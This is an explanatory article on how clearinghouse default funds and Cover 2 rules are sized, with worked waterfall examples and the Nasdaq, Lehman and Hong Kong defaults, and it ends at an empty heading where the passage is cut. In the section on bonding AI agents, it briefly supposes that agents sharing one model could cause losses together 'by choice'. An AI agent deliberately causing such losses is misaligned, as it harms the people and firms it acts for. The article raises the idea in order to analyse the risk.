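# Clearinghouse default funds sized to the failure of the largest members, and what they imply for bonding AI agents that share one model

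## What does a clearinghouse guarantee, and against what?

A clearinghouse, also called a central counterparty or CCP, is a company that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer in the financial trades it handles. Each side then has a contract only with the clearinghouse, so if one side fails, the other still receives what its contract promises. The guarantee protects a trader if the other party cannot pay, but a trader who bought at a bad price still loses money.

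Clearinghouses date back to the late 19th century, when they were mainly used to offset payments in commodity futures (contracts to buy or sell goods later at a price fixed now), according to Rehlon and Nixon's *Central counterparties*, a 2013 Bank of England primer. They spread to bonds, shares and options, and after 2000 to "over-the-counter" contracts, which two firms negotiate directly with each other. The collapse of Lehman Brothers and the near-collapse of the insurer AIG in September 2008 showed how large over-the-counter positions could grow unnoticed and with too little collateral. A year later, G20 leaders agreed that all standardised over-the-counter derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price or rate) should pass through clearinghouses. By February 2013, clearinghouses had cleared 41% of outstanding interest-rate swaps. The World Federation of Exchanges' *The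 Role of CCPs*, citing a 2025 article, gives an estimate of 76.9% for all interest-rate derivatives.

Only clearing members may deal directly with the clearinghouse. They are firms, mostly banks and brokers, that have shown they are creditworthy, can raise cash at short notice and have reliable operations. The five clearinghouses that the Bank of England supervised in June 2013 had between 18 and 170 members each. Everyone else must use the clearinghouse as a member's client. In Rehlon and Nixon's example, a construction company with a floating-rate loan wants fixed payments, so it asks its bank for a swap. The bank finds a broker willing to take the other side. The bank and the broker are both members, and each ends up with a contract with the clearinghouse.

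### One trade, and what a failure leaves behind

Suppose Bank A agrees to buy one million barrels of oil from Broker B in three months at $80 a barrel, and both are clearing members. The clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones, a step called novation. Bank A now buys from the clearinghouse at $80, and the clearinghouse buys from Broker B at $80. If the price of oil changes, the clearinghouse gains on one contract exactly what it loses on the other, so its book is balanced, or "matched".

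When members have many trades, the clearinghouse can also offset what each member owes against what that member is due. In Rehlon and Nixon's example, Bank A owes Bank C £8 million, Bank C owes Bank B £10 million and Bank B owes Bank A £6 million. If all three contracts go through the clearinghouse, A and C each pay it £2 million and it pays B £4 million. Bank B, which stood to lose up to £10 million if C failed, now has a claim of £4 million on the clearinghouse.

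If Broker B fails, the clearinghouse must still honour Bank A's contract, but nobody is left on the other side to supply the oil. The clearinghouse has to replace B at whatever price it can get, either by buying in the market or by auctioning B's position to the surviving members. If oil has risen to $86, it loses $6 million replacing a contract struck at $80, but it loses nothing if oil has fallen to $75. Haene and Sturm (2009), in *Optimal Central Counterparty Risk Management*, a Swiss National Bank working paper, call this loss replacement cost and treat it as the main risk for any clearinghouse, whatever it clears. The loss depends on the size of the failed member's position and how far the price has moved against that position.

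A loss therefore occurs only if a member fails and the market has moved against that member's position. These events are not fully independent. In *Central Counterparty Risk*, written at JP Morgan from a member bank's point of view, Arnsdorf (2011) assumes in his model that members are more likely to fail when markets are already under stress, and allows for the possibility that the failure itself will disrupt prices further.

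### Variation margin, initial margin and the default fund

The clearinghouse first stops losses from piling up. At least once a day it revalues every contract, collects the day's loss from the side that lost and pays it to the side that gained. These payments are called variation margin. If oil goes from $80 to $83, Broker B pays $3 million and Bank A receives $3 million, and both contracts in effect start again from $83. If B fails the next morning, the clearinghouse is exposed only to price changes from $83 onward.

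That remaining risk lasts from B's last payment until the clearinghouse has replaced B's contract, a period Arnsdorf puts at two to five days. Initial margin is the collateral each member posts to cover the loss its own portfolio could cause in that time if it fails. Bank A posts it as well as Broker B, because the price might have moved the other way. Clearinghouses calculate the amount from past prices and current positions. They recalculate and collect it at least daily, according to the *Primer on Initial Margin* (2025) from CCP12, the clearinghouses' trade association.

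International standards require initial margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of those losses. The European rules (*Chapter VI Margins* on the UK's official legislation site) require at least 99.5% for over-the-counter derivatives and 99% for other instruments. If the clearinghouse estimates a 99% chance that oil will rise by no more than $4 while it replaces the contract, Broker B posts $4 million. If oil then rises from $83 to $86, B's own money covers the whole $3 million loss. Initial margin has mostly been enough in past defaults. Rehlon and Nixon report that it was enough at UK clearinghouses when Lehman Brothers and the broker MF Global failed.

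The 99% figure limits how often a loss may exceed the margin, but not how large that loss can be. Arnsdorf models losses beyond the margin with a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for prices that occasionally make very large moves. In his model the chance of a loss greater than x is p × (M/x)^α, where M is the initial margin, p is the chance that a loss exceeds M (typically around 1%), and a higher α makes large losses rarer. When a loss does exceed the margin, the average excess is therefore M/(α − 1). This is half the margin if α is 3 and the whole margin if α is 2, so Broker B's $4 million would fall short by an average of $2 million or $4 million.

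Raising margin when markets become volatile helps only in part, because members must find the extra cash just when it is scarce. In May 2026, the two global standard-setters, a committee of central banks (CPMI) and the association of securities regulators (IOSCO), opened a consultation on how clearinghouses should measure and disclose the responsiveness of their margin to market conditions, according to A&O Shearman's *CPMI and IOSCO consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026).

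The default fund is for the hundredth case, when a failed member's initial margin runs out and the clearinghouse must draw on money that all members have paid in advance. Members' contributions change more slowly than margin. Clearinghouses typically set them once a month from the average risk each member has brought, according to the Bank of England's *Central counterparty resolution execution and resolvability outcomes* (2026). The table follows Broker B's contract from its last payment at $83, with $4 million of initial margin in hand.

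| Oil price when the clearinghouse replaces the contract | Loss | Paid from B's initial margin | Left for the default fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 | none | none | none |
| $86 | $3 million | $3 million | none |
| $93 | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |

B's own contribution to the fund goes toward the $6 million before the other members' contributions do, in a fixed order called the default waterfall. *Dear Prudence, won't you come out to play?* (Murphy and Nahai-Williamson, 2014), a Bank of England paper, describes the same division between margin and the fund. Variation margin covers what a position has already lost, initial margin covers nearly all losses in ordinary conditions, and the fund is for losses in stressed conditions. For clearinghouses that matter across several countries, international standards base the minimum on the two members whose simultaneous failure would cost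 most, a rule called Cover 2.

A clearinghouse's guarantee depends on the money behind it. Rehlon and Nixon list three clearinghouses that failed after their members could not pay: one in Paris in 1974 during wild swings in the sugar market, one in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 after defaults on palm oil contracts, and one in Hong Kong after the 1987 crash, which shut the city's stock and futures exchanges for four days. Margin and the default fund are usually available only when a member defaults, so losses from a cyberattack or a failed investment have to be covered by the clearinghouse's own capital or through any separate loss-sharing rules it has.

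### Why members share the last part of the loss

A clearinghouse would not need a shared fund if every member posted enough collateral to cover its own worst case. Haene and Sturm work out how much collateral that would take, using an example with ten identical members. Each could leave a loss of up to 100 when it fails, with every amount up to 100 equally likely. If the unit is $1 million, covering the worst case with margin alone takes $100 million from each member, or $1 billion in all. A shared fund that can cover the same $100 million loss takes $10 million from each.

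When members share losses through a default fund, each may lose money because another fails. If collateral costs its owner 0.03% per period and each member has a 0.05% chance of failing and leaving a loss, margin alone costs each member $30,000 a period. A fund alone costs about $23,000, made up of $3,000 for collateral and roughly $20,000 in expected payments for other members' failures. A mixture can cost less than either, and Haene and Sturm put the best one at about $44 million of margin and $5.6 million of fund contribution per member, which costs $15,000.

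That last figure is too low. They subtract a member's collateral from the average loss of $50 million, so they count the surviving members' losses as zero once the collateral reaches $50 million, although half of all losses would be larger than that. Including those larger losses moves the best mixture to about $33 million of margin and $7 million of fund contribution, at a cost near $21,000. The mixture is still the cheapest, the fund alone is second, and margin alone is the most expensive. Their more general finding that margin alone is never the cheapest arrangement if collateral costs anything also still holds.

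All of this depends on Haene and Sturm's stated assumption that at most one member fails per period. If two members fail together and each leaves a loss of $100 million, margin alone covers both losses, while the fund covers only the first. The saving comes entirely from failures being rare and mostly separate. If each of ten members has a 1% chance of failing in a given period and the failures are unrelated, two or more fail together about 0.4% of the time, and all ten practically never do. If the failures are perfectly linked, all ten fail together 1% of the time, and no survivors remain to share the loss.

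Between those extremes, the case for pooling weakens gradually. *Central counterparties and their financial resources* (Nahai-Williamson, Ota and colleagues, 2013) finds in a numerical model that a shared fund brings less benefit when members are more likely to default, and also when extreme losses are unlikely. In either case, the clearinghouse does better to rely more on collateral from the member that defaults. Arnsdorf describes each member as in effect insuring the others' extreme losses. A member's risk can therefore rise even when its own positions don't change.

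### Bonds for AI agents

The same choice arises for anyone who has to guarantee the conduct of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as placing orders or moving money. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, acting for a person or firm, and many instances can run on the same model. A bond is money that someone posts for an agent and forfeits if the agent causes a loss the bond covers. A model group is all the bonded instances that run on one model. A joint failure occurs when many agents cause losses in the same short period, whether by malfunction or by choice.

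Asking each of several thousand agents for a bond equal to the worst damage it could do would tie up a very large sum, nearly all of it idle, while small bonds would leave victims without full compensation whenever an agent did serious damage. The obvious compromise seems to be a small bond for each agent with a shared fund behind it, much as clearinghouses combine initial margin with a default fund. Clearinghouses have also had to decide how much to hold against several large failures at once, which can't be worked out by the usual insurance method of averaging over many unrelated losses. However, clearing members are separate firms with their own managers and trading books, whereas the agents in a model group share one model, so an input that leads one of them into an expensive mistake may do the same to the rest.

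## Who pays, and in what order, when a member fails?

When a member can't make a payment it owes, the clearinghouse can declare it in default. It must then find other firms to take over the member's contracts, which determines the size of the loss. It covers the loss with money it holds or has a right to call in, following the order of its default waterfall.

Suppose Broker B, the oil seller from the earlier example, has a larger position this time. It has sold 50 million barrels, other members have sold another 50 million, and the buyers hold contracts for all 100 million. B last paid its variation margin at a price of $83 a barrel, and it has posted initial margin of $4 a barrel, or $200 million. Oil then jumps to $93, a bigger move than the clearinghouse had planned for, and B can't pay the $500 million it owes.

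### Finding new owners for the contracts

Delay can use up a failed member's collateral before the clearinghouse has sold anything. Nataf, a broker and the largest member of the Paris sugar clearinghouse, had missed its margin payments by 25 November 1974. The clearinghouse let it keep registering trades until 2 December, and by then Nataf's initial margin had run out, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021).

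After declaring a default, the clearinghouse tries to move the failed member's clients to other members. For instance, a company that fixed its interest rate with a swap through Bank A can keep the swap if another bank agrees to take the company on as a client. Clearinghouses moved Lehman's client accounts this way while winding down Lehman's own positions, according to *The Lehman Case*, published by the clearinghouse trade association CCP Global. Each client that moves leaves the clearinghouse with fewer contracts to sell.

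Next, the clearinghouse can hedge what remains. In B's case it could buy oil contracts on another exchange, so that a further rise in the price would earn it roughly what B's contracts lose. *Central counterparty default management auctions* (2020), from the global standard-setters CPMI and IOSCO, describes the options. Hedging also tends to improve the bids in a later auction, because bidders ask for less compensation when the portfolio carries less risk. However, a hedge in a different product may not offset the failed portfolio's losses exactly. Other traders may also notice the clearinghouse buying, guess that a member has failed, and push the price up before it finishes buying.

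Suppose the clearinghouse goes straight to an auction, because hedging 50 million barrels in a disturbed market might cost more. Each surviving member names the compensation it wants for taking over some of B's contracts at the market price of $93. One will take 20 million barrels for $1 a barrel, another will take 20 million for $1.50, and a third will take 10 million for $2. In the format that CPMI-IOSCO calls a modified Dutch auction, every winner receives the terms of the last bid accepted. The clearinghouse therefore pays all three members $2 a barrel, or $100 million in total. Adding the $500 million price move brings its loss to $600 million. With interest-rate swaps, a clearinghouse can usually hedge most of the risk first, and it would more often sell the whole portfolio to a single bidder.

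Clearinghouses have several ways to get better bids. Some require members to bid and fine those that don't. Some ask for a price to buy the portfolio and a price to sell it, and reveal only afterwards which applies, which makes it harder for bidders to trade ahead of the result. If the bids are still too low, the clearinghouse can split the portfolio into smaller pieces, invite more bidders, or give them more time.

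### The order of payment

The clearinghouse now has $600 million to find. The amounts in the table are invented, but the order is the usual one.

| Layer | Available | Used | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's initial margin | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| B's default fund contribution | $20 million | $20 million | $380 million |
| The clearinghouse's own capital (skin in the game) | $10 million | $10 million | $370 million |
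| Surviving members' default fund contributions | $170 million | $170 million | $200 million |
| Assessments on surviving members | $170 million | $170 million | $30 million |
| Reduction in gains owed to members | up to $1,000 million | $30 million | none |

The clearinghouse uses its own $10 million after B's money runs out, partly so that it has a reason to manage risk carefully. It then uses the surviving members' contributions. Some clearinghouses start with the contributions of members that bid badly or didn't bid in the auction, but the order among survivors doesn't matter in this example because the clearinghouse uses up the whole fund.

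The clearinghouse doesn't normally use the surviving members' initial margin to cover a failed member's losses. In many countries the law reserves that margin for the obligations of the member that posted it. Even where the law allows the clearinghouse to use it, the affected members would have to replace it at once or cut their positions in the middle of a crisis, as CPMI-IOSCO's *Recovery of financial market infrastructures* (2014) points out.

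Assessments are the first layer of money that the clearinghouse doesn't already hold. It bills the surviving members, often in proportion to their fund contributions, and some clearinghouses cap the bill. In this example the cap equals each member's original contribution, so the clearinghouse can raise $170 million when it needs $200 million. Without a cap it could bill for the full $200 million, but members wouldn't know in advance the most they could lose. CPMI-IOSCO considers uncapped calls workable for some clearinghouses, particularly those that clear securities. Members may be unable or unwilling to pay, so many clearinghouses can also reduce what they owe.

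The main tool of that kind is variation margin haircutting. The price of oil has risen by $10, so the clearinghouse owes the buyers of 100 million barrels $1,000 million in variation margin. It still collects in full from the members that lost, but it pays the buyers only 97% of their gains, which covers the last $30 million. It can do this immediately because it is withholding money it would otherwise pay out. The cost falls only on members whose contracts have gained, and some of them may have no overall gain. Bank A, for example, might have bought oil through the clearinghouse to offset an equal loss on a contract elsewhere, and the haircut would leave it with a net loss. Paying members less than they are owed also damages confidence in the clearinghouse's guarantee, so CPMI-IOSCO places this tool after the rest of the waterfall.

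Reducing gains covers a loss, but it doesn't supply 50 million barrels. If nobody had bid for B's contracts at an acceptable price, the clearinghouse would still have owed buyers twice as many barrels as the remaining sellers owed it. It could then force members to take B's contracts, or cancel ("tear up") half of every buyer's contracts at a price it sets. The buyers would receive the value of the cancelled contracts at that price, subject to any reduction in gains, but they would lose their protection against further price rises.

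In total, B has paid $220 million, the clearinghouse $10 million and the other members $370 million. The other members have covered nearly 62% of the loss, although B alone held the contracts that caused it.

### Refilling the fund

The default fund is now empty, but the surviving members are still trading and another of them could fail. International standards therefore require clearinghouses to have rules for rebuilding the fund. According to CPMI-IOSCO, a clearinghouse should be able to refill it by the next business day if necessary, but its rules shouldn't trigger the refill automatically. A large bill during a crisis could put more members in difficulty, so the clearinghouse has to judge how quickly to collect the money.

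Refilling the default fund adds to what each survivor pays. A member that had contributed $17 million, a tenth of the survivors' total, loses that money, pays another $17 million in assessments, and then pays a third $17 million to restore its contribution. The member still owns the third payment, but it has to raise $34 million in cash within days, just after a price shock. To limit this, a clearinghouse can keep part of its assessment rights for refilling, reserve the new money for future defaults, and let members manage how many refills they face after the first.

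### Nasdaq Clearing, 2018: one trader

In September 2018, Einar Aas, a member of the Swedish clearinghouse Nasdaq Clearing, defaulted. He was a Norwegian who traded electricity futures on his own account. His losses used up his collateral and part of the clearinghouse's own capital, and then two-thirds of a default fund. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, describes his position as a bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow.

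Nasdaq based Einar Aas's margin on the largest two-day price movements of the previous year. It then gave him a 50% reduction for holding Nordic and German power contracts together, assuming the two prices would keep moving together. It added no charge for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a Nordic power market that had been shrinking for a decade.

On Monday 10 September, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy drove the two prices apart. The gap on next year's contract widened by €5.56 in a day, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq had set its margin model to cover a move of about €4. Aas had met every margin call the week before. Nasdaq made an extra call that Monday. He didn't pay it in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8.20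 the next morning.

Nasdaq invited four of the 166 members of its commodities market to bid in a closed auction. It wanted bidders that could take a large part of the position and feared that selling more openly would move prices further. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. The table shows where the money came from. Its figure for the default fund is the loss minus Nasdaq's own €7 million.

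| Layer at Nasdaq Clearing | What Nasdaq used |
|---|---|
| Collateral provided by Aas | All of it (amount not public in 2018) |
| Nasdaq's first layer of capital, €7 million | All of it |
| Commodity default fund, €166 million from other members | About €107 million |
| A further layer of Nasdaq's capital | None |
| General default fund covering all Nasdaq's clearing services | None |

Aas's portfolio had accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in the commodity service, so the margin was a poor guide to how much of the fund he could use up. He was the only member to default, although FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many other members' losses exceeded their margin in the same period.

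On Thursday 13 September, Nasdaq gave members two working days, until Monday 17 September, to refill the fund. It also added 200 million Swedish kronor (about €19 million) of its own capital for 90 days. If another member had failed in that time, Nasdaq would have used this money before the rest of the fund, and the members' new contributions last. Nasdaq also raised margins, especially on positions that depended on the gap between two prices. The higher margins moved some of the risk from the shared fund back to the members that held the positions.

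The members eventually recovered much of what they had paid. Their final losses were between 250 and 350 million kronor, or roughly €24 to €33 million at the rate Nasdaq used in 2018, according to *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), the decision on the case by the Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen. Nasdaq had paid them about €20 million. The rest of what they recovered may have come from Aas, since Nasdaq had promised to pursue him and share out the proceeds.

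Finansinspektionen found that Nasdaq had kept Aas's contracts and auctioned a set of new ones whose value moved in the opposite direction, although it had announced late on 12 September that it had closed out the portfolio. Nasdaq then held both sets until June 2019, having assumed that it would take two to four days to sell most of the contracts. It argued that the two sets together formed a perfect hedge. The supervisor disagreed, because the contracts had different terms and paid out at different times, and Nasdaq's own margin model still showed some risk in the combined position. It found that Nasdaq had exposed itself and its members to further losses and had given them a misleading picture of the risk.

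Finansinspektionen, the supervisor, also criticised how Nasdaq had chosen and checked its members, of whom Aas was the only individual. Nasdaq set the minimum capital for each category of member regardless of the size of a member's position, and checked members' finances once a year from their annual reports. Separately, Nasdaq made a mistake in its margin calculations in 2015 and found it only in November 2018, when it was collecting about €50 million too little, €42 million of it from one member. Finansinspektionen issued Nasdaq a warning and a fine of 300 million kronor.

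### Lehman Brothers, 2008: one member with many contracts

Lehman had a far larger portfolio than Aas, yet its failure cost other members of the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet nothing. Lehman's interest-rate swaps there had a face value of $9 trillion, in 66,390 trades across five currencies, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). From the day of the default, 15 September, experienced traders from member banks helped the clearinghouse hedge the main risks. Within eight days, its exposure to Lehman had fallen by more than 90% (LCH.Clearnet, 2008). It auctioned the hedged portfolios, one for each currency, between 24 September and 3 October.

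The whole process used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted for the swaps, and LCH.Clearnet never touched the default fund. BIS attributes the difference from Nasdaq mainly to the portfolios. Lehman's was fairly balanced and belonged to an even larger market, so the clearinghouse could offset the risk and had time to arrange a sale. Aas had one concentrated position in a small market. LCH.Clearnet also completed the vast majority of Lehman clients' requests to transfer positions by late September, according to Global Custodian's *LCH.Clearnet Greatly Lowers Lehman Risk Exposure*.

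The size of a failed member is a poor guide to how far down the waterfall the loss will go. In December 2013, a small Korean broker failed after a trading error, and the surviving members lost more than $40 million refilling the default fund, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018). But as with Aas and Lehman, only one member defaulted, and enough solvent firms remained to deal with it.

### Hong Kong, 1987: dozens of members

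Several members failed together at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange in October 1987. The trader Robert Ng and a few associates held more than half of the positions that would gain if the Hong Kong share index rose, and had bought them through a small number of members. Many of the other buyers were small investors who had borrowed from their brokers to post margin. A fall in the index would therefore cause losses for many clients at once, and then for the members responsible for their debts.

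On Monday 19 October the index fell by about 11%, more than the roughly 8% that initial margin covered. After Wall Street crashed later that day, the stock and futures exchanges closed for the rest of the week. Nearly 30% of the margin due went unpaid, more than the total resources of the separate company that guaranteed the trades. That company had no default fund shared by the members, so the waterfall included no money from surviving members to absorb the loss.

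The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that cancelling the contracts wasn't workable because many sellers had bought the shares in the index and sold futures against them. If the exchange had cancelled the futures at a price above the market, these sellers would have lost money on them and had to sell their shares, which would have pushed the market down further.

The government, the guarantor's shareholders and the exchange's members agreed on a HK$2 billion rescue instead. The government's share came from its Exchange Fund, with matching support from local financial institutions, according to a British minister's answer to parliament (Hansard, 1987). When the markets reopened on 26 October, the index fell by 33% and the futures by 44%, and 45 members defaulted. Some paid late, but the exchange had to liquidate the positions of 34. The rescue money covered the losses, and the exchange was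 able to continue.

Brazil's BM&F clearinghouse almost failed in 1999 after a currency devaluation caused two of its members to default.

### What the survivors have to be able to do

Every layer after the clearinghouse's own capital comes from the members that haven't failed. They lose their contributions, pay the assessments and refill the fund, and the clearinghouse also needs some of them to lend it traders and bid for the failed portfolio. A member that can pay may still be unable to bid. CPMI-IOSCO lists capital and liquidity rules, limits on position size, and a lack of expertise in the product among the obstacles. Commercial firms such as energy companies may also have strict limits on taking risks unrelated to their own business. Nasdaq's members, which included municipalities and municipally owned companies, shared the cost of Aas's default even though Nasdaq had looked to only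 a few members as bidders.

The same banks may also have to do all this at several clearinghouses at once. When Lehman failed, LCH.Clearnet was the only clearinghouse for interest-rate swaps. There are now more, with largely the same members, and Sourbes, in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management*, reports that this could strain the process.

If a surviving member responsible for a fifth of the assessments can't pay in B's case, the clearinghouse collects $136 million instead of $170 million and has to take $64 million from the buyers' gains instead of $30 million. The buyers then receive 93.6% of what the clearinghouse owes them. If the member that can't pay is also in default, the clearinghouse has to sell that member's contracts too. It has one fewer possible bidder, and the remaining members have already used up their capped assessments on B. The new defaulter's margin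 can cover some of the second loss, but no shared fund is available for the rest until the survivors have paid to refill it.

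## How is the fund sized to the two largest members?

A second member may fail before the survivors have refilled the default fund, so clearinghouses collect enough in advance to survive more than one large failure. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which CPMI and IOSCO published in 2012, sets the international minimum in Principle 4, on credit risk.

The Principles are standards that each country has to write into its own rules. CPMI and IOSCO monitor how 28 jurisdictions are doing this, according to CPMI-IOSCO's *Resilience of central counterparties (CCPs)* (2017). The two bodies also reviewed whether the standards on clearinghouses' resources were adequate, and responded with more detailed guidance but no new standards, so the 2012 minimum still applies.

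### Which clearinghouses must meet Cover 2

Australia's rules follow Principle 4 closely. Standard 4 of the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* requires every clearinghouse to cover its exposure to each member with a high degree of confidence, mainly through initial margin. Each clearinghouse must also hold additional resources for stressed markets, in an amount that depends on the type of clearinghouse.

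Cover 2 applies to two types of clearinghouse. The first has a "more complex risk profile", for instance because the products it clears can jump in price when a company defaults, or tend to lose value when its members are failing. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower defaults, can do both. The second is systemically important in more than one jurisdiction. Authorities judge this by where its members are, how much of its business comes from each country, which currencies it handles, and whether the law requires traders to use it. All other clearinghouses need to meet only Cover 1, so one that clears a single country's shares may have to plan for just one large failure.

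A Cover 2 clearinghouse must be able to survive the default of "the two participants and their affiliates" that would cause the largest combined exposure in "extreme but plausible market conditions". Affiliates are companies in the same group, so if a bank has two subsidiaries that are both members, the clearinghouse has to assume they fail together. The standard gives no figure for "extreme but plausible", and each clearinghouse chooses its own scenarios within its regulator's rules. The two failures are a minimum, because the standard requires clearinghouses to consider a wide range of scenarios that includes this one.

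### From price moves to a single number

A clearinghouse sizes its default fund from each member's stressed loss over initial margin, which is the loss the member's portfolio would cause in a stress scenario minus the initial margin it has posted. Broker B's contracts cost the clearinghouse $600 million when oil reached $93, and B had posted $200 million, so its stressed loss over initial margin was $400 million. The default fund and the clearinghouse's own capital totaled only $200 million, so the clearinghouse would have failed even Cover 1 if its stress scenarios had included $93 oil.

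Murphy and Nahai-Williamson work through the calculation for a clearinghouse with four members and three scenarios. Each member has a house account for its own trades and a client account for its clients' trades. The clearinghouse applies each scenario's price moves to each account, sets any profits aside, and subtracts the account's initial margin from its loss. It then adds the results for each member's two accounts. Each sum in the table lists the house account first and the client account second, in millions of dollars.

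| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 80 + 500 = 580 |
| Member 2 | 160 + 140 = 300 | 70 + 110 = 180 | 200 + 240 = 440 |
| Member 3 | 100 + 15 = 115 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 250 + 280 = 530 |
| Member 4 | 0 + 340 = 340 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 250 + 50 = 300 |
| Two largest losses | 340 + 300 = 640 | 180 + 90 = 270 | 580 + 530 = 1,110 |

The last step is to add the two largest losses in each scenario and take the highest total. Scenario 3 gives the highest, so the Cover 2 requirement is $1,110 million. Under Cover 1 it would be $580 million, and covering all four members would take $1,850 million.

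The "two largest members" are the two that would leave the largest losses, and they can change from one scenario to the next. Member 4 leaves the largest loss in scenario 1 and the smallest in scenario 3. A member can also be one of the two without taking much risk itself. Member 1 leaves the largest loss in scenario 3 because of its clients, who account for $500 million of the $580 million.

The requirement also doesn't rise with every increase in risk. Member 2 could add positions that raised its loss in scenario 3 from $440 million to $530 million, and the clearinghouse would still need $1,110 million. If Member 3 added the same $90 million of loss, the requirement would rise to $1,200 million. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson call this unusual, since adding risk normally raises a risk measure.

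The example makes two simplifications that affect the numbers. First, it does not apply spare margin in a member's house account to losses in its client account, although European rules allow this. If Member 4 had $100 million of spare house margin, applying it would reduce the member's loss in scenario 1 from $340 million to $240 million.

The calculation also assumes that no two members belong to the same group. Suppose Members 2 and 4 were subsidiaries of one bank. The clearinghouse would treat them as a single participant with a loss of $740 million in scenario 3, and the requirement would rise to $1,320 million. If Members 1 and 3 were the affiliates instead, the requirement would be $1,550 million, with Member 2 as the second participant. No member's positions change in either case, so the requirement depends heavily on which members count as connected. AI agents that have different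 owners but run on one model raise the same difficulty.

### The European rule has two tests

The European Union's main law on clearinghouses, EMIR, sets one test for the default fund and another for all the money a clearinghouse holds in advance. *Article 42 Default fund*, published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, requires the fund to be able to withstand the default of the member with the largest exposure, or of the second and third largest if their combined exposure is larger. Article 43 requires the fund and the clearinghouse's other prefunded resources together to withstand the default of the two largest members. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2013), which contains the detailed rules, repeats both tests in its article on stress testing.

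The table applies the two tests to the same four members, again in millions of dollars.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 340 | 180 | 580 |
| Second and third largest together | 415 | 170 | 970 |
| Minimum for the default fund | 415 | 180 | 970 |
| Minimum for the fund and other prefunded resources | 640 | 270 | 1,110 |

The fund alone must therefore hold at least $970 million, and the clearinghouse needs another $140 million from other prefunded resources. Assessments don't count, because members pay them only after a default.

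Within a scenario, the gap between the two tests is the second-largest loss or the difference between the largest and third-largest losses, whichever is smaller. If the three largest members would leave equal losses, the gap is zero and the fund alone has to meet Cover 2. If one member would leave a far larger loss than the rest, the gap is the second-largest loss.

The clearinghouse's own capital can cover some of the gap. The Delegated Regulation sets the minimum skin in the game at 25% of the capital a clearinghouse must hold, and a clearinghouse with several default funds has to divide this among them in proportion to their size. If the example clearinghouse had one fund and a capital requirement of $200 million, its skin in the game would be at least $50 million. With that minimum, it would still need $90 million, and the simplest way to get it would be to ask members to contribute more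 to the fund.

Some clearinghouses collect the full amount from members. In *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment*, Armenti and Crépey (2017) describe the European fund rule as only a regulatory minimum and note that some default funds equal the sum of the two largest exposures.

The European text is less direct than Principle 4 about affiliates. The Delegated Regulation requires resources that cover the two members with the largest exposures, but requires the clearinghouse only to "examine" the losses from other companies in their groups. A separate article requires it to consider group dependencies when setting the minimum size of the fund. A clearinghouse that followed only the stress-testing article could leave affiliates out of the total, but it would have trouble justifying the size of its fund under the other article.

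### The UK and the United States

The UK kept the European rules after it left the EU, and *Title IV Requirements for CCPs*, the UK version of the law, contains the same two tests. The Bank of England plans to move most of these requirements into its own rulebook, and it consulted on the proposals until 18 November 2025 in *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025). The Delegated Regulation is one of four sets of technical standards that would move, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE consults on future regulatory framework for CCPs* (2025). In May 2026, the Bank said that it had "recently consulted" on the rulebook, which would stay aligned with international standards. The proposals would therefore change where the two-member rule is written more than what it requires.

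The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures and swaps clearing, adopted a Cover 2 requirement for systemically important clearinghouses in 2013, according to Murphy and Nahai-Williamson. Cover 2 rules are also common in the United States for setting prefunded resources more generally, according to Heilbron and Schwartz (2026), in *Central Counterparty Management of Liquid and Prefunded Resources*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research.

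### Dividing the fund among the members

The Cover 2 calculation gives the total size of the fund, which the clearinghouse then has to divide among its members. European and UK rules require contributions in proportion to exposure, so each member pays the fund's total multiplied by its share of all members' exposures.

If the clearinghouse measures exposure by the losses in scenario 3 and sets the fund at $1,110 million, each member pays 60% of its own stressed loss over initial margin, because the fund is 60% of the $1,850 million total. Member 1 pays $348 million, Member 2 $264 million, Member 3 $318 million and Member 4 $180 million.

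If Members 1 and 3 then fail in scenario 3, their own contributions cover $666 million of the $1,110 million loss. Members 2 and 4 lose the other $444 million, which is everything they paid in, so the fund is empty even though the clearinghouse met Cover 2.

Clearinghouses can also divide the fund in proportion to initial margin, an allocation rule that Armenti and Crépey give as an example. Margin is easier to observe than a stressed loss, but it can greatly understate how much of the fund a member might use, as it did with Einar Aas at Nasdaq. If Member 1 had posted only a tenth of the initial margin, it would pay $111 million under this method instead of $348 million, although its failure would cost the most.

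The clearinghouse also has to decide when to measure exposures. If it looked only at positions on the day it resets the fund, a member could close some trades just beforehand and reopen them afterwards. Armenti and Crépey suggest including exposures from the days between resets to prevent this.

The Bank of England proposes that clearinghouses dividing up the fund also consider how easily they could move each member's clients to other members, according to Mondaq's *Bank of England consults on regulatory framework for CCPs*.

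A member's initial margin depends on its own trades, but its fund contribution also depends on what other members do. Suppose new trades by Member 1's clients raise its loss in scenario 3 from $580 million to $800 million. The Cover 2 requirement rises by $220 million, to $1,330 million. If the clearinghouse enlarges the fund and reallocates contributions by exposure, Member 1 pays $166 million more. The other three members pay the remaining $54 million, although their positions haven't changed.

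### Extra margin for a member that outgrows the fund

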